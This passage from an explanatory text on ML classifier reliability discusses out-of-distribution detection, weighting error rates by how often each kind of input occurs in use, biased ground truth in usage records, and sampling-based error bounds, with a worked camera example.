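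Hodge and colleagues ask for measurable requirements, such as a stated false-positive rate at a stated detection rate, instead of "a robust OOD detector". They also criticise researchers who treat in-distribution inputs as safe and OOD inputs as unsafe. Even a network that is right 99% of the time may be dangerous if the remaining 1% leads to accidents. When a detector flags an input, the safety argument may no longer apply, because it was made for a particular domain.

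To turn coverage into evidence about errors, an engineer needs to know how often each kind of input occurs and how often the classifier fails on it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine the two by dividing the input space into small cells:

chance of an error on the next input = sum over cells of (share of use × error rate in the cell)

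Suppose a camera system takes 90% of its images in daylight, 9% at dusk and 1% in snow, with error rates of 0.1%, 1% and 20% respectively. The chance of an error on the next image is 0.38%, and more than half of it comes from snow. A test set with equal numbers of daylight, dusk and snow images would show an error rate of about 7%. Zhao and colleagues warn that developers often balance their training data in this way, so the data may not represent actual use.

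The method also shows how little can be concluded where coverage is missing. Zhao and colleagues demonstrate it on points in a square, which they divide into 62,500 cells. Some cells contain no data, so their correct labels are unknown. The method treats the classifier's own most common prediction there as correct, on the assumption that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. If the classifier is consistently wrong about an empty cell, the method will count its errors as correct. Images have thousands of dimensions instead of two, so nearly all of their cells would be empty.

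### Records of use and benchmarks

The chemical studies measured errors on held-out molecules, and Meyer and Pebesma used simulated landscapes, so neither provides a record of a test in daily use. Unlike a benchmark, such a record would show, for example, how many flags a test raises in an ordinary week and what people do about them. Hodge and colleagues note that too many false alarms slow a system down and make operators distrust it. A long record can also reveal gradual changes that a fixed test set leaves out, such as crops growing taller around a farm robot.

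Records of use usually lack the correct answers, and the gaps are not random. A regulator who rejects a prediction may order a laboratory test, which reveals the true value. If the chemical is inside the model's domain and the regulator accepts the prediction, often nobody tests the chemical, since the model was used to avoid testing. Testing therefore reveals errors on flagged inputs more often than errors on covered ones, so predictions for covered inputs can look more reliable than they are.

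A benchmark includes the correct label for every input. Experimenters can run many tests on the same inputs, or remove a class from the training data and retrain the network to see what changes. None of this is possible with a log of past decisions. But people choose a benchmark's inputs, and a classifier in a vehicle or laboratory may encounter a very different mix.

An organisation can estimate the classifier's error rate on inputs that pass the coverage test by having experts check a random sample of them. If they check 500 and find no errors, the error rate among covered inputs is below 0.6%, with 95% confidence. This estimate holds only while the covered inputs come from the same distribution, so the checks have to continue for as long as the classifier is in use.
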